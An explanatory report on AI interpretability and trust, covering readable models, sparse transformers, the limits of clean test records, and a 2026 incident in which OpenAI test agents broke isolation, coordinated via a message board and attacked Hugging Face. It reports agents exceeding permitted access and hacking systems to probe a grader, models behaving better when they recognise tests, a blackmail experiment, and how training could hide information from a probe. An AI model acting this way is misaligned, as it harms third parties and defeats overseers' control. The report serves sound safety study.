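The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram uses the term computational irreducibility for processes whose outcome nobody can predict without, in effect, carrying out every step. One possible example is a simple procedure that starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. From 26 this takes 10 steps and from 28 it takes 18, but from 27 it takes 111, and the numbers climb to 9,232 on the way. The Collatz conjecture, which nobody has proved, holds that every starting number eventually reaches 1.

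*Exploring Collatz Dynamics with Human-LLM Collaboration* (2026) only conjectures that this process may be irreducible, because a problem that no known method has solved may still have a solution. It also cites the mathematician John Conway's 1972 result that no procedure can settle the question for every process in a broader family. That result doesn't settle it for the particular rule of tripling and adding 1, just as Katz's result for networks in general doesn't settle it for a particular network.

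A process can also look irreducible but have a shortcut. In the logistic map from the second section, each x leads to 4x(1 − x), and the value after n generations is sin²(2ⁿθ), where θ is the angle whose squared sine is the starting value. With this formula and a good calculator, a person can find the tenth generation or the thirtieth without computing the earlier ones.

People could still understand an irreducible process. Anyone who has read the Collatz rule knows exactly how the process works, and a rough argument explains why the numbers should come down. Each odd number leads to one tripling and then, on average, two halvings, so a typical round multiplies the number by about three-quarters. People might likewise understand an irreducible network's method and general tendencies, even if they could get its exact answers only by running it. Irreducibility would still be a problem for safety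 if people needed to know whether the network would ever do a particular thing on any input it might receive.

### Explanations too long for a person

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued that an accurate account of an advanced AI system may be too long for a person to hold in mind, and that a shorter one would be inaccurate. A counting argument partly supports this. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits (ones and zeros), but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ descriptions shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits. A network's weights are a string of bits, so most possible networks have no complete description much shorter than their weights.

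But training does not pick weights at random, and a useful explanation can leave out a lot. The formula for modular addition left out part of the network's output, but that part seems to have been mostly noise. However, a short description may explain nothing. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the starting random numbers specify AlphaZero completely, and none of them is very long, but they would not help a chess player see why it sacrificed a knight.

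The length of the whole explanation also matters less if people can divide it into parts. No engineer knows all of a large operating system, but an engineer can look up one part and understand it without reading the rest. This works for a neural network only if it has parts that people can understand separately, and researchers have to examine networks to find out. None of these arguments shows that trained networks are unknowable or that good explanations of them exist.

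### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center believes that such explanations exist, though people may not be able to read them. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would look for a reason and expect to find one.

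The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture that someone could prove or disprove. It concerns reversible circuits, which turn strings of bits into strings of the same length and never give two inputs the same output. If a circuit works on 30-bit strings, about a million of its possible inputs end in ten zeros. If it shuffled strings at random, roughly one in 1,024 of those inputs, or about a thousand, would give an output that also ended in ten zeros. The chance that none would is less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴. Yet a circuit that flips every bit has no such cases, and the reason is obvious, since an input that ends in zeros always gives an output that ends in ones.

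The conjecture is that every circuit with this unlikely property has it for a reason that someone could state fairly briefly. More exactly, there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a hint. For every circuit with the property, some hint of reasonable length makes the program accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no hint does. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. With 99%, the hint only has to make the coincidence unsurprising, much as the argument about halvings does for the Collatz process. It doesn't have to prove that the circuit has the property.

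*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes moving the question from circuits to neural networks with random weights. The paper proves that very wide networks give nearly independent outputs for different inputs if the neurons' non-linear function averages zero over a bell curve of inputs. The function used in the nine-number network averages about 0.4, which would have to be subtracted from it. With nearly independent outputs, a striking pattern would again be an outrageous coincidence.

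A trained model is surprising in the same sense, since random weights would almost never predict text well. If the idea behind the conjecture is right, something in the structure of the weights explains why the trained model does. The evidence for this idea comes mainly from the history of mathematics and physics. *Returning to ARC*, a post by the Center's executive director, claims that people in those fields have eventually explained nearly every surprising result of this kind. That record probably makes the idea look stronger than it is, because unexplained puzzles are easier to forget than those that became textbook theorems.

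Even if the conjecture is true, people might still not understand how the networks work. The Alignment Research Center does not assume that humans will be able to understand the structures relevant to safety, so it looks for explanations that software can use, for example to estimate how a network behaves without running it on examples. For instance, anyone can calculate from the weights that the counting network's average output is ⅔ and the comparing network's is ⅓ when their inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Center would like to calculate how often a large model would do something catastrophic, even if the behaviour is too rare to appear in any test.

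So far, the Alignment Research Center has a method that estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights more efficiently than running them on samples. Trained networks have much more structure, and the Center admits that it does not fully understand how to use structure in an estimate in even one non-trivial case. *Returning to ARC* describes an explanation of a model such as GPT-5.6 as very likely possible in principle, but puts the chance that finding one is practical below 50%. It gives the Center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

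### Three rules that matched COMPAS

People could avoid the problem if readable systems worked as well as black boxes. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that for decisions such as parole they often do. It mainly criticizes the practice of building a second, simpler model to explain a black box. Nobody would need the black box if the second model matched it perfectly. If the second model matches it 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the user doesn't know which. The account of modular addition is consistent with this argument, since it was good enough to replace the network.

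A second model may even give similar answers for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, the American courts' reoffending score. The simple model used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race as well. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only things that are correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. (This would not make its effects fair, but it would change what needs fixing.)

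For the same task, a learning program called CORELS produced this list of rules from records in Broward County, Florida. The first rule that applies decides the case.

| Rule | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–20 and male | Arrest within two years |
| Aged 21–23 with 2–3 prior offences | Arrest within two years |
| More than three prior offences | Arrest within two years |
| Anyone else | No arrest |

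COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information, yet its false positive and false negative rates were similar to those of a simpler model based on a person's age and number of offences. The long questionnaire also makes data errors more likely. If a clerk mistypes 1% of the entries, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one error. The simpler model's inputs are few enough for anyone to check.

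CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases. Finding the best list is another problem that is hard in the worst case, and trying every list might take until the end of the universe. CORELS eliminates most of them mathematically, and it found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute. This is another reason not to assume that a problem that is hard in the worst case will be hard in practice.

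The comparison with COMPAS is weak evidence against neural networks, because COMPAS isn't one. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it. The comparison therefore favors the three rules only over a model that is secret and needlessly complicated. Rudin also cites more relevant studies of reoffending, in which readable models did about as well as standard machine learning.

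A larger limitation is that these results come from tables with a few meaningful columns. "Age" and "prior offences" already mean something, so a rule that combines them does too. A photograph consists of millions of brightness values, and a rule about one of them would be useless and unreadable. Rudin makes her claim mainly for data with meaningful features. She grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but thinks designers can build some readability into image classifiers without losing accuracy.

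She used this approach to help predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, from data that included engineers' written notes and cable records from the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. But being able to read the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. However, people first had to decide what information to extract from the notes, and nobody knows what list of such features would be enough for a system to hold a conversation.

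Rudin proposes that governments consider forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. The rule could remove many unnecessary black boxes from courts and banks. It would not affect chatbots, because nobody has built a readable system that does the same job.

### Transformers made mostly of zeros

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make language models themselves more readable. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to every number in the residual stream. The researchers trained small transformers on Python code with the usual procedure, but after every step they set all but the largest weights to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights until, in the most extreme models, only about one in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few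 connections, so the model has little room to spread one concept over many neurons.

To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while it still performed well, replacing each removed part's activation with its average value. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. When they removed only the circuit, the rest of the model did badly on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

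One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has nine connections. One neuron responds to both kinds of opening mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the text, an attention layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list, meaning a list inside a list. Suppose each open bracket counts as 1. A simple list of 10 tokens with one open bracket averages 0.1, and a nested list of the same length with two averages 0.2. But a nested list of 40 tokens averages only 0.05, so it looks simpler than the simple list. The researchers predicted from the circuit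 that long nested lists would fool the model, and the prediction was correct. These lists also fooled ordinary transformers of similar ability. Correctly predicting a mistake that nobody had been looking for is better evidence of understanding than giving a plausible description.

Gao and his co-authors explained by hand the circuits for three tasks, which they chose because the tasks looked simple. Each took about a day's work. Even then, only the quotation circuit was well separated from the rest of the model. Its main parts have 41 connections, including the nine it uses. The corresponding parts of the bracket circuit have 283, and secondary parts add 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that many of the remaining weights in such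 models have a readable purpose of their own, which was not true of the ordinary models it tested.

To be this readable, a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, both to train and to run, as an ordinary model of the same ability. At a given size, a sparser model is easier to read but worse at predicting text. A larger model can improve on both, but the researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They expect better methods to reduce the computation needed, but not enough for weight-sparse models ever to match the best ordinary ones. They also allow that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

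They would therefore like to use sparse models to study ordinary ones. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar test on a second task had a weaker effect. They suggest building sparse counterparts to study narrow but important behaviours, such as deception.

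Sparsity reduces capability, but it is only one method of making systems readable, so this loss doesn't show that capable systems have to be opaque. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 became easier to interpret after design changes that engineers had made for other reasons. If something similar holds for language models, their individual neurons may become readable without any further loss of capability, but researchers would still have to work out how the neurons combine.

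### Using the tools during training

Goodfire, where Cammarata works, wants to use interpretability tools to influence what a model learns. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model trained on sums written in the style of a pirate. Ordinary training would make the model better at arithmetic but also more inclined to talk like a pirate. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to estimate which features each training step would strengthen, and wants developers to be able to keep the improvement in arithmetic without the pirate style.

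Deleting the pirate direction from each update isn't enough, because the examples still reward pirate talk and the model eventually learns another way to represent it. Goodfire says other algorithms avoid this problem.

Many safety researchers worry that training a model against a reading tool will make the tool unreliable. The small probe in the third section, which multiplied three activations by 1, 0 and 2 and flagged totals above 1.5, shows how this could happen. Suppose training penalises high scores. The model could stop representing harmful content, as the developers want, or it could move the same information to the second activation, which the probe multiplies by 0. Activations of 0.2, 3.0 and 0.1 score only 0.4, and later layers can learn to use the information in its new place. Both changes satisfy the penalty equally well, but the second leaves the developers with a dangerous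 model that the probe doesn't flag.

Goodfire accepts that simple versions of the idea fail in this way. To reduce false statements, it used a probe to reward the model during training, but ran the probe on a frozen copy that read the model's output. Training cannot move information around inside the frozen copy, so the model can improve its score only by writing something different. Goodfire reports that this method reduced false statements and held up over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe still worked on the trained model too.

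This is encouraging, though it comes from a company whose business is interpretability. A model trained this way could still learn to write falsehoods that the frozen copy does not recognise. Probing for false statements is also easier than probing for deception by a model that has learned that developers are checking it.

Goodfire also suggests using lightweight tools during training and keeping different, more thorough ones for a final test. This would make the test more independent, but only if the two sets of tools fail in different ways. Goodfire notes that the most successful tools so far rely on the same assumption about how models represent information, so a model that learned to evade one might evade the others too. It calls all such solutions hypothetical for now and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them to train a frontier model.

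## Can a system be trusted on its test record alone?

People rely on many things they cannot explain, because those things have worked well in the past. If that is reasonable for neural networks too, a long run of good results could justify using one whose inner workings nobody can read. Medicine is the best support for this view. Doctors have often prescribed drugs without knowing how they work, and have kept unusually good records of how patients fared.

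### Metformin and its relatives

Metformin lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. According to *Repurposing Metformin for Vascular Disease* (Triggle, Marei and colleagues, 2023), doctors first used it in 1957, and an estimated 150 million people now take it every day. Researchers still disagree about how it lowers blood sugar. Most explanations concern the liver, which makes less glucose in people who take the drug, but researchers have also found effects in the gut. *Beyond the Liver* (Khan and Khan, 2026) reviews evidence that a brain protein called Rap1 plays a part. Mice that lacked Rap1 in the forebrain responded much less to low doses of metformin, though they still responded to other diabetes drugs. Nobody knows yet whether this matters in humans.

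Doctors did not have to know how metformin worked before prescribing it, because trials measured what they most wanted to know. A 20-year British study, published in 1998, found that among 1,704 overweight patients, those on metformin had larger reductions in risk than those on intensive treatment with insulin or an older class of drugs. *From Current Therapeutics to Multitarget Ligands* dates the American regulator's approval of metformin to December 1994, by which time Europeans had been taking it for 37 years. Doctors also prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked.

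Some defenders of opaque tools in medicine argue that a tested result often deserves more trust than an explanation. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because those people were developing more cancer than participants who didn't receive it. If an opaque network finds 95 of every 100 tumours and a readable model finds 90, choosing the readable model means missing five more tumours.

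This is a strong argument, but its defenders attach conditions. They want hospitals to use a network only for the exact task researchers have tested it on, compare it with ordinary care in a trial, and keep checking it afterwards. Few AI products have a test record of that quality.

Even a good record may reveal a danger only after people have been harmed, as happened with phenformin and buformin, two stronger relatives of metformin. American and European doctors widely prescribed both drugs in the 1960s. The review *Metformin* reports that they left the market in the late 1970s because they carried a higher risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

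### Reliability without following the steps

Physicists have made a similar choice with Monte Carlo simulations, which work by random sampling. They used these simulations even though some were impossible to follow in practice. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, credits Humphreys with noticing about thirty years ago that debates over the simulations might also apply to neural networks.

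Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, explain why it can be reasonable to trust a system on its test record alone. They build on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a reliable espresso machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable one is just luck. The drinker doesn't have to know how the machine works to rely on it. Likewise, a scientist can be justified in believing the result of a reliable simulation without following its steps.

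The scientist still needs grounds for calling the simulation reliable. Durán and Formanek give four, and a history of success is only one of them. Another is verification and validation, checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. They also list robustness analysis, which tests whether models built in different ways agree, and expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself. They do not try to measure how much reliability each adds.

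Only some of Durán and Formanek's reasons for trusting simulations apply to neural networks. Engineers can verify a weather simulation against the equations it is supposed to solve, but nobody has written down the equations that a chatbot should follow. To illustrate robustness, Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one tracking individual people and the other whole populations. The simulations' agreement is informative because they work so differently, but two networks trained on the same data may agree because both have learned the same mistake. Trust in a neural network therefore has to depend more on its test record than Durán and Formanek's trust in a simulation does.

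Doboszewski and Elder attach a similar condition in their study of black hole imaging, where telescopes sample the sky so sparsely that many very different images fit the same data. They think astronomers can establish that an opaque method is reliable without examining its inner workings, but should trust it only where other methods provide an independent check. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject often has no such check.

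Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to learning about the world from an opaque model is what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about. She compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to melanoma, so they can use the network to understand why a mole needs a biopsy. Its training photos were mainly of white skin, so this does not extend to everyone. Another network predicts diseases from medical records. It was surprisingly bad at predicting uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is weak evidence of illness. This suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions instead of disease.

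The third network predicted people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs, scoring 91% for men and 83% for women when given five pictures of each person. Its makers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth shape both the face and sexual orientation. But the network also picked up grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones. The high score was evidence that the photos contained some clue to sexual orientation, but it didn't show which clue.

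Sullivan's comparison makes a good case that opacity alone does not prevent understanding. But people have to know roughly what a network responds to before they can look for evidence that the same thing matters in the world. To find this out, she relies partly on saliency maps, some of which barely change when researchers randomise a network's upper layers. Her question also differs from whether a network is safe, since doctors might learn a lot about moles from one that occasionally makes a disastrous mistake.

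### The fallacy of inscrutability

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that people who call a system inscrutable excuse its owners too easily. Someone decided that the system was good enough to use and must have had reasons. Regulators can ask for those reasons, the assumptions behind the design, and the test results. Kroll would call it malpractice for a bank to have no good evidence that its credit model works. He thinks careful validation makes a system much more understandable than a detailed account of its mechanism does.

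Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher at Princeton, has used the same phrase. VentureBeat describes the fallacy as the belief that people must fully understand a system's internals to use or regulate it responsibly. Kapoor said that "interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour and pointed out that developers can filter a model's responses without looking inside it.

Kroll and Kapoor are right that not knowing how a system works is no excuse for not testing it. Kroll's argument works best for a system with a definite purpose, such as deciding who gets a loan. The makers of a general chatbot cannot list everything people will ask it to do, so they cannot show that it is fit for each use. The filters Kapoor recommends are often trained networks themselves, in which case people trust them because of their test records too.

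### Models that learned the wrong lesson

In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned readable rules, including the rule that asthma *lowers* the risk of death. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the extra treatment worked. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the care that was keeping them alive. According to a 2015 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues, the most accurate of the models was a neural network. The team decided against using it on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern and nobody could tell what else it had learned.

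An ordinary test would not have caught the problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% would die without it. The test data come from the same hospitals as the training data, so 5% of the asthmatic patients in the test data die too. The test would therefore rate a model that predicts 5% as accurate and one that predicts 20% as badly wrong. Testing on more patients from these hospitals would only add to the apparent evidence for the wrong model.

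Defenders of opaque tools reply that the model accurately predicted who dies under normal care, and could even help doctors find patients who need more care than they currently get. In their view, the mistake would be to use it for a different decision, such as whom to send home. They are right, but the accuracy figure does not show which decisions the model can support. Finding that out requires knowing how the hospitals treated the patients in the data. A trial in which the model decided who went home would also have exposed the error, but some patients would have died as a result. Caruana's team later built a readable model that learned the same pattern, and a doctor could see the effect of asthma in that model and remove it.

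John Zech and colleagues found a similar problem in 2018 with networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, using images from several hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network could identify which of the two an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, using clues such as the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. A network meant to detect pneumonia could therefore do quite well by recognising the hospital.

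Zech and his co-workers scored a network by how often it rated a random image with pneumonia as more suspicious than a random image without it, so guessing would score 50%:

| Method | Test images | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images | Mount Sinai and NIH | 93% |
| The same network | Indiana University | 82% |
| Ranking images only by hospital | Mount Sinai and NIH | 86% |

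The network had learned something about pneumonia, since it reached 82% at a hospital that was not in its training data. But anyone who saw only the 93% would have expected too much of it elsewhere. Testing it at another hospital exposed the weakness without anyone having to read the weights, which is a point in favour of testing. This worked because the researchers suspected that the hospital might matter, but nobody knows all the conditions that testers would have to vary for a chatbot.

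### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose a system has passed every one of *n* tests. If it fails each test with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of passing them all is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a system fails each test independently with probability *p*, its chance of passing all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls as *p* rises. Statisticians often use 5% as the cutoff. Setting the chance equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of happening.

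| Tests passed without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

Ten thousand clean tests are compatible with 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but developers cannot establish that from the tests alone. To lower the bound from 300,000 failures to one, they would need three billion clean tests, three times as many as the uses in question.

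Medicine has the same difficulty with rare side effects. The review *Metformin* puts the rate of lactic acidosis among people taking the drug at roughly 3–9 cases per 100,000 person-years. A trial that followed 1,000 patients for ten years would have less than one case on average and could easily have none. Among 150 million users, the same rate means about 4,500 to 13,500 cases a year, some of which would have happened without the drug.

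Whether a bound is good enough depends on how much harm each failure does and whether anyone can catch it. Wood and Rebera imagine a security system that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard who reviews the footage before acting can see the mistake, but nobody has that chance if the same system controls a weapon that fires by itself. Likewise, an agent that sends emails or changes files without approval needs a much better record than a chatbot whose user reads every answer before acting on it.

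The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If 10,000 tests consist of 100 questions, each reworded 100 times, a model that can answer one version can probably answer most of the others. The record might then provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests, and the bound would be closer to 3% than to 0.03%.

### When use differs from testing

The bound applies only if the tests are a fair sample of the inputs the system will receive in use. Suppose a model fails on every request of one unusual kind, which makes up one in a million of the test questions. Ten thousand tests have only about a 1% chance of including such a request. If people then discover the weakness and exploit it, so that these requests make up one in a thousand real uses, a billion uses would contain a million failures, over three times what the bound allowed. Jailbreaks work somewhat like this, because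 attackers look for the inputs that the developers missed.

The system may also change. Metformin tablets contain the same molecule they did in 1957, so each year of use adds to a single record. But companies frequently retrain or replace their models, and the old version's record is only indirect evidence about the new one. Wood and Rebera point out that when this happens every few weeks or months, a model may be obsolete before anyone has fully reviewed it.

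### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a drug, a language model can also behave differently because it is being tested. Researchers call a model's ability to recognize a test "evaluation awareness." Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on the road.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Test scenarios often have telltale features, such as an invented company or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to misbehave. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental OpenAI training run. Researchers usually measure this by looking for remarks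 in the model's reasoning that the situation is a test, so the figures miss cases where the model recognised a test without writing that it had.

The blackmail experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that models sometimes behave better because they recognise a test. The model attempted blackmail in none of its original 180 runs, which by the calculation above puts the upper bound on its rate at 3/180, or about 1.7%. The rate rose to 7% when the researchers suppressed the directions linked to recognising a test. Even if 7% is not the real rate, the 1.7% bound was misleadingly low for situations in which the model doesn't seem to notice that it is being tested.

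More tests would not solve this problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real situations and 1% of the tests it doesn't recognise, but it recognises 99% of tests and never misbehaves in those. In 10,000 tests, it would fail to recognise about 100 and misbehave in about one of them, so it would have a 37% chance of a perfect record. In ten million tests, developers would see about 1,000 failures and estimate the rate precisely at 0.01%, a hundred times lower than the rate in real use. It would be better to make the tests harder to tell from real use, or to examine what the model does in real use, as the researchers did with the cars.

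### What an auditor gains from access

An outside auditor who can only send questions and read answers has to rely on this kind of testing. In a 2024 paper, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that such access is not enough for a rigorous audit. They distinguished it from white-box access, which lets an auditor work with the weights and activations, and outside-the-box access, which provides information such as the training data, the documentation and the developer's own test results.

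An auditor who has a network's weights can search for failures instead of finding them by chance. Suppose the makers of the counting network from the first section promise that its output will never be negative. The network passes all four tests in which the inputs are 0 or 1. With the weights, an auditor can also calculate the slope of the output with respect to each input. At (1, 1), where the output is 0, both slopes are −1, so raising either input must push the output below zero. At (1.5, 1), for example, h₁ is 2.5 and h₂ is 1.5, so the output is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. In a language model, the same kind of slope can guide a search for wording that gets past the safety training, though less directly, because text comes in separate tokens and the auditor cannot move smoothly from one to the next.

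An auditor with the weights can also briefly train the model further. If a model refuses to explain how to make a poison, an outsider may be unable to tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has only learned to refuse. If a little training on unrelated harmful requests removes the refusals and the model then answers correctly, it already had the knowledge. This matters most for models whose weights the company publishes or someone might steal, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model in the same way. The auditor can also train probes on the activations, or repeat a test while suppressing the directions linked to recognising that it is a test, as in the blackmail experiment.

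The weights would have been of limited use in the pneumonia case. An auditor might have learned from them that the network lowered its estimate for asthmatic patients, but not that hospitals had been sending those patients to intensive care. Learning that required knowledge of the data and the hospitals, which is why Casper and his colleagues asked for both kinds of access. Similarly, an auditor of the X-ray networks would have seen a warning sign in a list of how many pneumonia cases came from each hospital, before anyone ran a test.

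Companies have reasons to refuse auditors access, since an auditor could leak the weights or the training data. Casper and colleagues suggest technical, physical and legal safeguards to make a leak less likely. For example, an auditor could run experiments on the company's own computers without being able to copy the model. The company would then have to let the auditor choose the experiments, because an auditor who runs only the tests the company has prepared learns little that isn't already in the company's own test record.

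## How do people lose track of systems they have built?

A company's record of its own tests is useful only if the company knows what happened in them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not discover the attack until a week after it ended.

People can lose track of a system in three ways. They may not know what it is doing, not know why it does it, or no longer be able to stop or repair it. Each of these can happen without the others.

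Suppose an engineer writes a short script to delete old files every night but mistypes a folder name, so the script deletes customers' invoices instead. The engineer can explain every line and switch the script off immediately, but doesn't know what it is doing. A doctor who prescribes metformin can measure a patient's blood sugar and stop the tablets, but can't say exactly why they work. Robert Morris, a graduate student, lost only the ability to stop his program. In 1988 he released it onto the early internet, where it copied itself from computer to computer. It spread much faster than he had intended because he had set it to copy itself one time in seven even onto machines that already had it. He soon noticed how fast it was spreading and, with a friend's help, sent out instructions for stopping it, but the program had clogged the network so badly that they arrived too late.

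From the start, people know little about why a neural network does what it does. Whether they know what it is doing and can stop it depends far more on how they organise the work around it.

### What OpenAI knew, and when

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI wanted to measure the most the agents could do, so it left off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

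| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchange notes through an internal software service, and some reach the internet | One team sees an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Agents taking ExploitGym use the same service as a message board | An alert leads responders to the test and the message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
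| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the service | Responders find signs of a takeover and take the service offline; the leaders in charge do not grasp that a message board exists |
| 8 July | Agents in a new round of tests set up another board | Unaware |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Unaware |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data are affected |
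| 19 July | Agents gain control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare findings | OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible |

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack by a swarm of autonomous agents and said it did not know which model was behind them (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It knew roughly what the agents had done, but OpenAI, the company running them, did not. The companies made the connection almost by accident, after OpenAI found some Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. As Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI then learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them in response to the attack.

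Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes the signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The table supports this. People at OpenAI had seen the message board in May and again in June, but the leaders who handled the crash in July didn't know about it. As with opacity, it therefore makes little sense to say that a system's activity is unknown without saying to whom. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The test itself probably also made the signals harder to interpret, because when models are supposed to be looking for security flaws, an alert about an agent probing the network can look like the test working as planned.

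The July repair also shows how people can fix a system without knowing what was wrong with it. OpenAI blocked the flaws it had found and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents had a new board that worked differently. Most of these agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained while the old board was in use. If the model had learned to use a message board during training, the habit was in its weights, and repairing the service could not have removed it.

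A company can't switch a model off everywhere until it knows where all the copies are. OpenAI could still step in, but doing so took a while. Responders stopped the running tests soon after they investigated the alert of 19 July, and by 23 July they reported that all work involving that family of models had shut down. Two days later OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model and the models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more saved version that it had only just identified.

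### Working out why the agents did it

About 1,200 agents used the new message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, work in its offices for six days and gave them about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and written as reasoning. (OpenAI could remove confidential material from the published version. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it notes this.)

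METR concluded that the models had probably broken in mainly to learn how the test's grader worked. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) had written that they did so to get the solutions to the test. To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to retrieve a secret string, the flag, by exploiting one particular flaw. The makers of the test estimate that 30–40% of the tasks cannot be done this way. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a shortcut for producing the flags. But they had also read the published description of the test and inferred that the grader would check *how* they had obtained a flag and fail any agent that had cheated.

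OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

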